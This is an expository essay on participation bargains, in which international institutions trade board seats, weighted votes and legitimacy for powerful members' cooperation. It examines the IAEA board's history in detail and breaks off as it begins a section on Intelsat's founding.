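# How International Institutions Trade Benefits to Powerful Members for Their Cooperation

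## Why institutions need powerful members, and what they can offer them

International institutions are bodies through which governments, and sometimes companies and foundations, set common rules or run common projects. Some, such as the United Nations (UN), include nearly every state, while others have a few dozen members and one technical job. Most have no army and no power to tax, so they rely on their members for money, technology and compliance, and members contribute very unequal amounts. Around 2000, Japan paid 1,600 times as much as Bangladesh into the regular UN budget, though each country had one vote, according to *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (2000).

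The powerful states and firms that an international institution most needs as members often have the least need to join. Nuclear inspections achieve little without the states that build reactors, and a vaccine fund can do little without the firms that make vaccines. These states and firms can get much of what they want alone or with a few partners, so the other members have to give them a reason to take part. In a participation bargain, an institution gives a powerful state or firm a benefit in return for its membership, money, technology or restraint. Governments have struck such bargains since 1945 over nuclear energy, communications satellites and global health, and proposals for governing artificial intelligence now borrow from them.

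Every bargain of this kind is limited by the powerful party's outside option, meaning what it could get by staying out and acting alone or with a smaller group. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave or ignore a rule it dislikes. The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), concludes that a state with attractive alternatives cannot credibly promise to follow disadvantageous rules on matters it cares about intensely. A body with many interchangeable members can survive a few departures, but one that depends on a handful has to keep each of them at least as well off inside as outside, even as their alternatives change.

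### The benefits on offer

Legitimacy is others' belief that an actor or rule is entitled to acceptance, and it reduces the resistance a powerful actor meets. Neighbours who would oppose one householder's parking plan will often accept the same plan once the residents' association has voted for it. Between states, the benefit can be large. Stone observes that even the United States, with its global military reach, finds force cheaper and more effective when it acts with an international organisation.

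Market access is the ability to sell in places or at volumes that would be unavailable or uncertain without the institution. For example, a baker who rents a stall in a covered market is paying for access to its Saturday shoppers. Norm influence is the ability to shape the rules, standards and definitions that others will follow. A phone maker whose plug becomes the common charger, for instance, avoids the redesign that its rivals have to make.

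Institutions can also offer powerful members control over decisions. Some reserve seats on their governing bodies for certain members, who don't have to be elected by the full membership. Five states hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency sets places aside for states advanced in nuclear technology. Other institutions use weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial distress, ties votes largely to the size of each member's economy, while the satellite organisation Intelsat tied them to use of its system. Some control rests on custom alone, such as the convention that a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank (Kahler 2026, *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*).

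Institutions find it harder to give members influence than legitimacy or customers. A rule that everyone accepts can help everyone under it, and a larger market can have room for more sellers. But vote shares always add up to 100 per cent, and in Kahler's account, one country's gain in influence is typically another's loss.

### The joining condition

A state or firm has reason to join when

share of the joint gain + side benefits − cost of constraint ≥ outside option

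or, in symbols, s × V + B − C ≥ O. Here V is what the joint project is worth to all its members together and s is the fraction that goes to the powerful member. B covers benefits that come on top of that share, such as legitimacy. C is what the member loses by having to follow common rules, wait for meetings and accept decisions it would not have made. O is its outside option.

In a hypothetical case, a leading state could build a system alone and earn 100. A joint project would be worth 180, and joining would bring the leader side benefits of 20 but also constraints that reduce its payoff by 5. If the leader receives half of the 180, its payoff is 90 + 20 − 5 = 105, so it joins. It would join for any share above about 47.2%, which leaves a little room to bargain.

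Now suppose that a cheaper design raises the leader's outside option to 120. Half the gain gives it only 105. To keep it in, the others must offer a share of at least (120 − 20 + 5) / 180, or 58.3%. They could instead keep the split at one half and raise the side benefits from 20 to 35. Loosening the rules would help but would not be enough by itself, because even with no constraint the leader would get only 110. This is why prestige, seats and influence over standards matter so much in real negotiations. They can reward a powerful member without changing how the project's proceeds are divided, although somebody usually gives something up elsewhere.

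The others can also sensibly give the leader only so much. At 58.3%, they keep 75 of the 180. If they could earn 80 without the leader, no division would satisfy both sides, because the two sides' outside options would add up to 200 and the project with its net side benefits yields only 195. Negotiations can therefore fail even when everyone is reasonable. They can also fail because nobody knows the true numbers and the leader gains by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

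### How votes and thresholds create vetoes

The value of a vote share depends on the threshold for a decision. For example, five members might have 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 of 100 votes. In the table, the leader always has 40 votes and only the threshold changes. The two higher thresholds are supermajorities, meaning requirements above one half.

| Votes needed | Who can block alone | What the leader needs to pass a proposal |
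|---|---|---|
| 51 | Nobody | One partner with 15 or 20 votes |
| 67 | The leader | At least two partners |
| 85 | The leader and the member with 20 | All the others except one member with 15 or 10 |

A member has a veto when its votes exceed the gap between the threshold and 100. Small members can gain from a high threshold as well. If the threshold is 67, the members with 20 and 15 votes can together block anything the leader proposes, because their 35 votes exceed the gap of 33.

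The IMF requires 85% of votes to amend its founding agreement or change the quotas that determine votes. The United States is the only country with enough votes to block these changes on its own, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note. It can therefore stop a reform that would remove its veto. In the Security Council, the great powers insisted on individual vetoes, and the smaller states insisted on a high voting threshold in return. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so even when those five agree, any seven of the ten elected members can block it by withholding their votes.

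Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, treat the choice of threshold as a trade-off between two costs. As the threshold rises, decision costs rise because more states must agree, while exploitation costs, the losses of outvoted members, fall. They survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that both permits efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They argue that quadratic voting could in theory do both. A member would buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number, so that one vote costs 1 unit and three cost 9, and would spend heavily only on what matters most to it. They concede that the idea may be too unusual to be adopted any time soon. Existing institutions still face the trade-off, which affects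 two terms in the joining condition. A veto lowers the leader's cost of constraint, but it may also make the institution worth less to everyone by slowing its decisions.

Lack of enforcement further limits the choice of voting rules. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli model a body that cannot force its members to follow a collective decision. They find that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases, because a majority gains little from a vote that the losers then ignore. Caro-Burnett (2022), in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, also starts from a self-enforcing arrangement and derives both voting weights and permanent seats with vetoes. Privileges for powerful members can therefore follow from a model of what makes an organisation workable, but this does not settle whether they are fair.

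Powerful states do not always ask for extra votes. When American officials designed the International Trade Organization in the 1940s, they at first preferred equal voting because they thought it suited the body's purposes. Archival work in *Designing The Multilateral Trading System* (2016) shows that they proposed weights like the IMF's only after the negotiations began to undermine US priorities, especially on balance-of-payments rules. The organisation never came into being, but part of its charter survived as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), where each member had one vote. According to Forethought, the Western powers were willing to join because GATT was mainly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. It constrained them so little that they had little need of weighted votes. By contrast, the United States wanted weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority,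 which regulates deep-sea mining, but did not get them and stayed out.

### Informal control

Voting rules show only part of what a powerful member receives. Stone's central claim is that organisations keep powerful states as members through informal procedures that accommodate them when their interests are strongest. *Controlling Institutions* concludes that formal rules generally protect the weak, while informal mechanisms exist primarily to serve the powerful.

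Stone argues that the IMF's weak executive board and strong management give the United States an informal channel of influence. If so, its influence should appear as exceptions to the lending rules for countries important to Washington when those countries urgently need money. Stone tests these predictions statistically against the Fund's records of loan conditions and traces the mechanism through five crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001.

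Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, reports that the results of routine bargaining over who gets what in the European Union reflect political and economic leverage more than the formal allocation rules, and that weak states do better during major reforms.

Informal control also has a drawback, because each time a leading state sets aside the ordinary procedure, it reduces the legitimacy that made the organisation valuable to it. Stone gives examples of institutions failing through too little American influence and through too much. Washington marginalised the Security Council when the Council would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The IMF favoured American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

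### Exit as insurance for weaker members

Weaker states also have conditions for joining, and they have reason to worry about what a dominant group will do once they join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model this risk in *Insuring the weak*. A core group can try to push through policies that transfer benefits from the weak members to itself, and the weak members can accept the policies, block them or leave, depending on the rules.

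Suppose membership is worth 30 to the weak members, and leaving in breach of the treaty would cost them 10. If they have neither a veto nor a right to leave, the core can take up to 40 before they prefer to leave. They would then end at −10, worse than if they had never joined, and governments that foresee this will not sign. The core can take at most 30 if members have a free right of exit, and nothing if they have a veto. When the core writes the constitution, it generally prefers to offer exit because it can take more than it could under a veto. The result changes if members are strongly tempted to cheat while others comply, because the core must already treat them well to keep them from cheating.

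Daßler and colleagues then looked at 264 organisations created between 1944 and 2014. Exit clauses appeared in 39 of the 94 that decided by unanimity (41%), in 70 of the 122 with majority voting and equal votes (57%), and in 37 of the 48 with weighted votes (77%). This association fits the insurance explanation, but the researchers do not call it causal, since founders settle voting and exit rules together.

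Some direct evidence of intent comes from an adviser to the US State Department, who wrote about the IMF's design in 1944. The adviser noted that small nations could withdraw if the large ones neglected their interests, and that this "acts as a brake" on members with many votes. Poland, Cuba and Indonesia later used the withdrawal clause.

Powerful states can also use exit clauses. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (2025) argues that declining powers have begun to use vetoes and threats of withdrawal to extort concessions or to sabotage bodies they can no longer steer. It suggests compensating these states for their lost influence with special vetoes or senior staff posts, and penalising powerful members that withdraw.

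### Restraint or pressure

G. John Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks why a state at the height of its power would accept limits on itself. The winner of a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order needs the other states' consent, and they will hold back if they fear domination or abandonment. So the winner practises what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint by binding itself to institutions that limit how it can use its power. In return, the other states commit to an order that favours the winner and may outlast its peak. The United States did this between 1944 and 1951 through the IMF, the World Bank, the UN and NATO.

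In Ikenberry's account, the leading state offers to accept real limits on its own power, because a promise that required no sacrifice would not reassure other states. He expects this trade to work best when the gap in power is wide and the parties are democracies, whose commitments are harder to reverse. He acknowledges that Washington restrained itself only partly, trying to lock other states in while staying as free as it could.

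Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), disputes the assumption that states which join voluntarily must be better off for it. He uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the ability of a few states to proceed without the rest, after which the arrangement that the rest preferred may no longer exist. Suppose a small state earns 60 under existing rules. Its larger partners then form a club, and the small state would now earn 30 outside it or 40 inside. It joins, and ends up 20 worse off than before the club existed. A later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, finds that the architects of Europe's monetary regime had this ability to remove the status quo.

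The founding of the World Trade Organization in 1995 happened in much the same way. Some GATT members did not want to accept the new commitments. The major traders agreed to withdraw from GATT and enter a new treaty, so other members had to join it too if they wanted to keep their GATT benefits when trading with them. Forethought quotes an account in which some members called this coercive but had little choice.

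Gruber's cases satisfy the joining condition. Every member does at least as well inside as outside, because powerful states have made staying out worse. A bargain can therefore last without being good for every member, and a long membership list is weak evidence that everyone benefits. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join, but disagrees with Gruber's explanation of why institutions have grown.

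### Trade or ratification

A sceptic could go further and argue that the benefits made no difference, because strong states would have had their way regardless and their seats and votes merely reflect that. Daßler and colleagues summarise realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by power, as the view that small countries get rules while great powers get the rules they want. Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, does not go that far, but asks for a better balance between power and cooperation in theories of institutions.

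The objection is serious because a powerful state's privilege looks the same whether or not anyone traded for it. The best reply in this literature comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies set up in 1989 as a temporary club against money laundering. The threat of losing access to American-controlled financial markets backed its standards, but Daugirdas and Linos find in *Back to Basics* (2023) that this threat was not sufficient. The founders widened participation partly because they needed the support of absent states and the endorsement of other international bodies. Russia went from the blacklist in 2002 to full membership in 2003, and in 2005 it supported a Security Council resolution urging all states to apply the standards. Participation has since grown to 205 jurisdictions, with unequal voting rights, so the Western powers gained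 wider compliance in return for giving up some exclusivity.

That case shows that a privilege can be part of a real trade, but every other supposed bargain needs its own evidence. Three tests help to sort these bargains.

The powerful party must have demanded the benefit. Negotiating records, rejected drafts and threats to stay out are good evidence of this, unlike the party's later satisfaction with its seat.

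A benefit counts only if the other members had to give up something to provide it, whether money, votes or freedom to act. The Security Council veto easily meets this test because the other members accepted a council that can do nothing against any of the five permanent members. An honorary title would not meet it, since the others give up nothing by granting one.

The benefit must also have changed what the powerful state did, leading it to join, pay, share technology or restrain itself when it otherwise would not have. This is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe what the state would have done without the offer. Cases where a state was denied a benefit provide a little evidence. The United States asked for weighted votes on seabed mining and stayed out when it did not get them, which suggests that votes mattered, although American opponents of the underlying treaty also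 had other objections. Changes over time are more informative. If a state's cooperation depended on the bargain, it should ask for new terms or start to leave when its alternatives improve or the other members withdraw what they gave.

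## Reserved board seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency, from 1945

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been based in Vienna since the late 1950s. It helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. A board of 35 member states makes most of its important decisions. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 designated seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the other 22 members are elected. Negotiators in the 1950s left good records of who demanded reserved seats and who objected. This makes the agency a useful case for studying whether such privileges secure cooperation, including for people who now propose AI agencies modelled on it.

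### The Baruch Plan

The first American plan for controlling nuclear energy offered the Soviet Union no privileges. At the start of 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the UN had just created a commission to plan how to control them. In March a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspection alone could not make national nuclear programmes safe, because much of the work needed to produce electricity is also needed to make bombs. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run the dangerous plants. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version of this plan to the UN commission.

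Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's official history, sets out the terms. The authority would manage or own all dangerous nuclear activity, take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and punish violators, and no state could veto its decisions. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making nuclear weapons, destroy those it had and share what it knew about nuclear energy. Until then it would keep its nine bombs. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme before it received anything, and the West would probably have led the authority that decided when the system was working.

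The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* explains that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, and the inspections as a threat to their sovereignty. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that every state would ban nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months before the commission turned to controls. The United States rejected this proposal.

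The Soviet Union's outside option was also better than most Americans realised. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme within days of Hiroshima. Many American officials thought a Soviet bomb might take 20 years, but it took four. Baruch also could not be sure of delivering the American half of the exchange. In July 1946 Congress passed a law that forbade sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed, and an early surrender of American weapons would have required another law.

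With the talks failing, the United States tried to preserve its monopoly. In October 1946 an American delegate suggested that the United States and its allies should control so much of the world's uranium that other countries would have to "pay the price of admission" by renouncing nuclear weapons. For several years the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, including the output of the Belgian Congo. This did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but it made a handful of uranium producers important, and in the 1950s they asked for seats on the agency's board.

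### Eisenhower's offer

By 1953 secrecy had failed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and American companies were beginning to fear that British and Canadian firms would take their reactor sales. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the countries with nuclear stockpiles each give some material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Unlike Baruch, Eisenhower did not ask states to hand over their nuclear plants or to accept punishment by an international body. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential account prepared for American diplomats, notes that he thought a great virtue of the plan was that work could begin before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection.

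Historians disagree about the purpose of the proposal, soon known as Atoms for Peace. Fischer, in *Looking back*, says it was chiefly disarmament, since the agency would reduce both sides' stockpiles until neither had enough material for a surprise knockout blow. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, sees the proposal as propaganda meant to distract from a huge American weapons build-up. Krige's best evidence is a planning note in which Eisenhower's aides suggested a contribution that the United States could spare but "it would be difficult for the Soviets to match". Moscow would have to either set back its weapons programme by matching it or look worse to the rest of the world by not doing so. The note shows that the aides expected the donations to hurt the Soviets more than the United States, but not that Eisenhower was insincere about disarmament.

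The American government also wanted a civilian reactor industry, but General Electric and Westinghouse would not develop the technology without financial guarantees. Officials used the race with the Soviet Union to persuade the companies. The officials also worried that the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer poorer countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and would win a propaganda victory if the United States had nothing to offer.

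The 1946 act still effectively banned American nuclear exports. In August 1954 Congress revised it so that companies could sell nuclear technology and materials to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The following March Eisenhower ordered generous help for friendly countries that wanted reactors. According to the Arms Control Association, the exports were meant to maintain American leadership, reduce Soviet influence and secure continued access to foreign uranium and thorium. None of these aims required an international agency, which became a problem for the IAEA almost as soon as it opened.

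### Going ahead without Moscow

The Soviet government at first tried to use the proposal to get something it wanted more, an unconditional ban on the use of nuclear weapons. In January 1954 it agreed to talks only if every second meeting dealt with the ban. In April it also objected to the agency itself, arguing that small donations would barely reduce the stockpiles and that power reactors would produce more weapons material as a by-product. An American adviser, Gerard Smith, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the Soviet foreign minister was better informed on this point than Dulles was.

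On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. American officials first approached Britain and Canada, and with their agreement added France and the two main uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. They later added two more producers, Australia and Portugal. The eight governments planned to write the founding treaty, the Statute, and set up the agency before inviting other countries.

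The Soviet Union's absence also changed what the United States was prepared to give. In November 1954 the US ambassador to the UN suggested that the agency might work better as a clearing house that matched suppliers with buyers than as a bank that held nuclear material. Fischer explains that there was no point in putting American material under international control if the Soviet Union kept all of its own.

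In November 1954 Moscow stopped insisting on a weapons pledge before talks on peaceful uses. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. American officials then partly returned to the idea of a bank.

Washington's decision to go ahead had worsened the Soviet Union's outside option. Until May 1954, Moscow could hope to block the agency's creation by refusing to take part. After that, staying out meant leaving the United States and its friends to run an agency that other countries would probably want to join. This resembles the "go-it-alone power" that Gruber describes, although here the state under pressure was a superpower. The timing fits this explanation, but the pressure cannot have been the only cause. Fischer doubts that any such agreement was conceivable in the last years before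 Stalin's death in 1953.

### Dividing up the board

The eight governments argued about the board more than any other part of the draft. A few countries would supply nearly all of the agency's material for years, so the negotiators thought it unrealistic to treat every member alike. They considered weighting votes by size of contribution, but experts advised that contributions were too hard to value. They also considered making Canada, France, Britain and the United States permanent members. According to the State Department's history, they decided against this because other countries would develop nuclear programmes and a permanent member might contribute little. A more practical difficulty was that all eight governments wanted permanent seats.

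The draft circulated in August 1955 gave the board 16 seats. Five would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five to the main producers of uranium and similar materials, and six to members elected by the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members. Forty governments sent comments. As Mayhew recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), an archival study of the board, Israel replied that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt suggested that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it.

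In October 1955, the Soviet Union asked for the permanent members of the UN Security Council to be permanent members of this board too. In the same note, it opposed privileged positions as a reason for keeping states out of the agency. Many other governments complained at the UN that eight countries were writing the rules for everyone. The United States responded by inviting Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the group, and the twelve met in Washington from February to April 1956.

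Belgium argued at these talks that uranium producers had a right to seats on the board because they were countries "without whom there would be no Agency". India opposed rewarding the countries that already had the most. Its delegate warned that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the board, the atomic age would see "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

India's delegation also proposed the compromise, which was to divide the world into eight regions so that a country could qualify by leading either its own region or the world. The twelve settled on 23 seats, and Mayhew lists who held them after the first General Conference in October 1957.

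| How a member qualified | Seats | Members in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five most advanced in nuclear technology | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in a region with none of those five | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Supplier of uranium or technical assistance | 3 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

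All twelve negotiating countries benefited from the formula. By Fischer's count, nine could expect a seat every year, as long as they kept their technical lead, and the other three would serve every second year. India, which had warned of colonialism, was among the nine. Belgium got less than it had claimed and had to alternate with Portugal. The only countries outside the group to receive comparable treatment were Japan, which got a continuous seat, and Poland, which alternated with Czechoslovakia.

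The seats were valuable because the board had unusual powers. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), the text that the twelve approved, lets the General Conference accept the board's budget or return it with recommendations, but not change it. The board also approves safeguards agreements and judges whether a state has broken them. In most UN agencies, the full membership makes the final decision on such matters.

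A designated seat carried one vote and no veto. The 13 designated members could outvote the ten elected ones on ordinary questions only if no more than one of them sided with the elected members, and they included the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia as well as the United States. The leading states mainly gained continuity. They sat on the board every year, built up experience that elected members lost when their two-year terms ended, and helped choose the next year's designated members, usually one another.

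When 86 states met in New York that autumn to approve the Statute, the twelve defended their text against almost every change to the board. The Philippines wanted to make the three supplier seats elected but did not press for a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. Mexico warned that Latin America would then want a guarantee too, and the proposal failed. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* summarises research by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who found that Americans and Soviets often understood each other strikingly well in these negotiations. The sharper conflict was between countries that had nuclear technology and countries that did not.

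### What the leading states gave in return

Joining the agency created only one legal obligation, to pay an assessed share of its costs. Members decided how much nuclear material to supply, and had to accept safeguards only if they received help through the agency. In terms of the joining condition, membership therefore placed almost no constraint on a nuclear power, at least on paper.

The agency's founders expected it to handle large amounts of nuclear material. Krige reports that the amount the United States offered for peaceful use grew from 100 kilograms to 40,000, while the Soviet Union had promised the agency 50. The Statute required the agency to acquire storage depots and laboratories as soon as practicable. But it never became a bank for nuclear material, or even much of a clearing house. Fischer reports that few of its projects involved significant quantities of material. It arranged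 the supply of only two power reactors, for Mexico and Yugoslavia, and its part in both was a formality. The two governments involved the agency because they wanted to keep a political distance from the real supplier, and the manufacturers sent the reactors and fuel to them directly.

Countries supplied the material and equipment through bilateral deals instead. The United States signed its first cooperation agreement under the new export law with Turkey in May 1955, two years before the agency existed, and had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Many members of Congress preferred bilateral deals because these let them decide who received American material, and they did not want an international body passing it to the Soviet Union or its allies. Buyers generally found a commercial contract simpler and no more expensive.

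Competition between suppliers also made it hard to insist on strict conditions. In February 1955 the United States sold India 10 tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons in some reactors, for a Canadian-supplied reactor that was four years from completion. That May it offered India a standard research reactor. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, declined and asked for a power reactor without essential safeguards, calling the safeguards onerous and rather insulting. The United States insisted on safeguards for that sale, but the Arms Control Association judges that the United States generally did not enforce its own rules very strictly, and that other suppliers were laxer still. India received more than $93 million in American loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, about three quarters of it for its first power station. The technology and materials it accumulated under Atoms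 for Peace helped it explode a nuclear device in 1974.

While preparing for talks on safeguards in 1955, American officials considered whether to abandon the export programme because it might spread the means to make weapons. They decided to continue, partly because they thought other suppliers, less concerned about diversion, would take the business.

The agency did receive money and a role. It started a full technical assistance programme in 1959, worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. Most American bilateral agreements also provided for the agency to take over their safeguards eventually, and in the 1960s its inspectors usually came in at the request of the two parties to such an agreement. This was a concession by the United States, which could have kept the inspections for itself. The agency's much larger inspection role, which began in 1970, came from a separate treaty, the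 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is doubtful that the reserved seats secured any of this cooperation. The suppliers demanded them, and complaints from Burma, Denmark, Egypt and India show that other members knew what they were giving up, but the evidence that the seats changed anyone's behaviour is much weaker. The Soviet Union agreed to take part on 18 July 1955, eleven days before the United States sent it the draft Statute and more than two months before the Soviets asked for a permanent seat. The seat may have helped keep the Soviet Union involved, but it can hardly explain why the country agreed to take part. The United States had proposed the agency and already had strong reasons to join.

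The final wording weakened the bargain further. The 1955 draft reserved the top five seats for the most important contributors, so a country that contributed little could in principle have lost its place. The 1956 text gave those seats to the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", whether or not they supplied the agency with anything. The eight countries that wrote the 1955 draft had refused to name permanent members partly because such a member might not contribute. Under the 1956 text, a leading state could supply its reactors and fuel through bilateral deals, bypassing the agency, and still keep its seat.

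### More seats, fewer of them reserved

Any change to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Within three years of the agency's founding, members wanted to change the board. In 1957 Egypt was the only country from Africa and the Middle East to win an elected seat, and several delegations said this broke an unwritten promise of a second seat for the region. In 1961 the General Conference agreed to add two elected seats and to guarantee a total of three to Africa and the Middle East and three to Latin America. But at the same meeting it again failed to elect an African candidate, so the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote as a stopgap. Some members called this second-class membership. The amendment came into force in 1963.

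The next change shifted the balance of the board much further.

| Date in force | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| 1990 (China seated from 1984) | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| Adopted in 1999, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

The 1973 amendment almost doubled the number of elected seats and abolished the three supplier seats. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal lost the alternating seats they had won as uranium producers. They could now compete for many more elected seats, though, and Czechoslovakia won one that year. West Germany and Italy joined the designated members, despite Eastern European objections that Western Europe would have too many of them. The General Conference approved the amendment by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

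Weaker members had unusual leverage when they negotiated this amendment. The nuclear powers needed states without nuclear weapons to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and accept inspections by the agency. A UN conference of those states asked for a broader board that same year. Even the Soviet Union, which opposed the plan that passed, argued that a badly balanced board might discourage countries from joining the treaty. Mayhew's account does not prove that the expansion was a concession to win those signatures, but elected members have not made a comparable gain since.

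In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats to the board. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the board seats. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Britain doubted that a larger board would be efficient. The sponsors cut their request to two seats, but for years the General Conference did little more than ask for further consultations.

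China joined the agency in 1984, during this dispute. The board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a tenth seat for the most advanced states so that China could have one. China has sat on the board since then, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. A major nuclear power got a new seat in a few months, while Africa and the Middle East had been asking for seven years. Agreement was easier because every existing designated member kept its place, but adding two elected seats would not have displaced anyone either.

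Belgium's remark in 1985 that no reform had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third" helps to explain the difference. A blocking third is enough votes for a group of states to stop decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The designated members had a little over a third of the board. Five more elected seats would have cut their share to 31%, whereas a seat for China raised it to 37%.

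Of the countries that the 1956 negotiators expected to sit continuously, only South Africa has lost its place. It left the board in 1977, during apartheid, and returned in 1995. Removing it didn't require amending the Statute, because the outgoing board fills the designated seats every year and can choose a different country, though it almost never does.

### The 1999 amendment

After 22 years of consultations, the General Conference agreed on 1 October 1999 to an amendment that would enlarge the board to 43 seats. Five of the eight new seats would go to designated members and three to elected ones. The campaign had begun with African and Asian demands for elected seats, but the amendment would raise the designated share of the board from 37% to 42%. It would come into force only after members had met two conditions.

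Two-thirds of all members must accept the amendment. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and 120 were needed. That threshold rises as the agency gains members, and was 96 in 2007. The agency received eight more acceptances between 2017 and 2025, about one a year, but new members have raised the threshold slightly faster than that.

Members must also agree on a list that assigns each of them to one of the eight regions. The board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those voting. Four members of a 35-member board can therefore block it, and so can 16 states in a conference where 150 vote. The main obstacle is which region to assign Israel to. In 1998 the Arab members said they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. The 90% threshold gave them the protection they wanted, and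 without it the amendment might not have passed. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some replied that the mere existence of one would be too sensitive a subject, and others said there were several.

The leading states share the blame for this deadlock with others. Mayhew finds that developed countries have generally resisted or slowed expansion, but many developing countries have not accepted the amendment either. Iran regards the whole structure as unfair and wants a more thorough reform. States that belong to no regional group cannot stand for election, so they perhaps have the most to gain from the list, yet most have not accepted the amendment.

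Failure to reform the board also hurts the designated members less than those who want change. If nothing changes, the outgoing board goes on designating the same 13 members each year, and no one has to renew the bargain of 1956. Members who want a different board must win over two-thirds of a growing membership and then 90% of those voting on the list. The board has 35 seats for about 180 members, so fewer than one in five sits on it at any time, compared with 23 out of 60 in 1957.

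Some states have made progress by other means. Kazakhstan had tried for more than 30 years to join a regional group. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run for the Far East group's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. Other members feared that the contest would disrupt the meeting, so they negotiated a deal on the conference floor to admit Kazakhstan to the group if nobody objected by November. Nobody did, and Kazakhstan is now a member. Twelve states still belonged to no regional group in September 2026.

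## Votes, contracts and technology in the founding of Intelsat, 1961 to 1973

In 1964 the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites. These satellites relay telephone calls and television between distant ground stations, and at the time only the United States had launched any. It let other countries own part of the system and vote on how to run it, although it could have owned the whole network and rented out capacity. In 1971 it agreed to give up much of the control it had kept. Intelsat's members owned the satellites together and voted in proportion to what they paid, whereas the leading members of the IAEA mostly supplied reactors and fuel outside that agency.

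### Why the United States wanted partners

The plan for Intelsat began as a response to Soviet successes in space. On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and two days later President John F. Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. A report from Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy proposed both to Congress on 25 May. Satellites offered the quicker victory because the United States already led in that technology. This account comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which presents Intelsat as a model for developing advanced AI and argues most fully that sharing the system served American interests.

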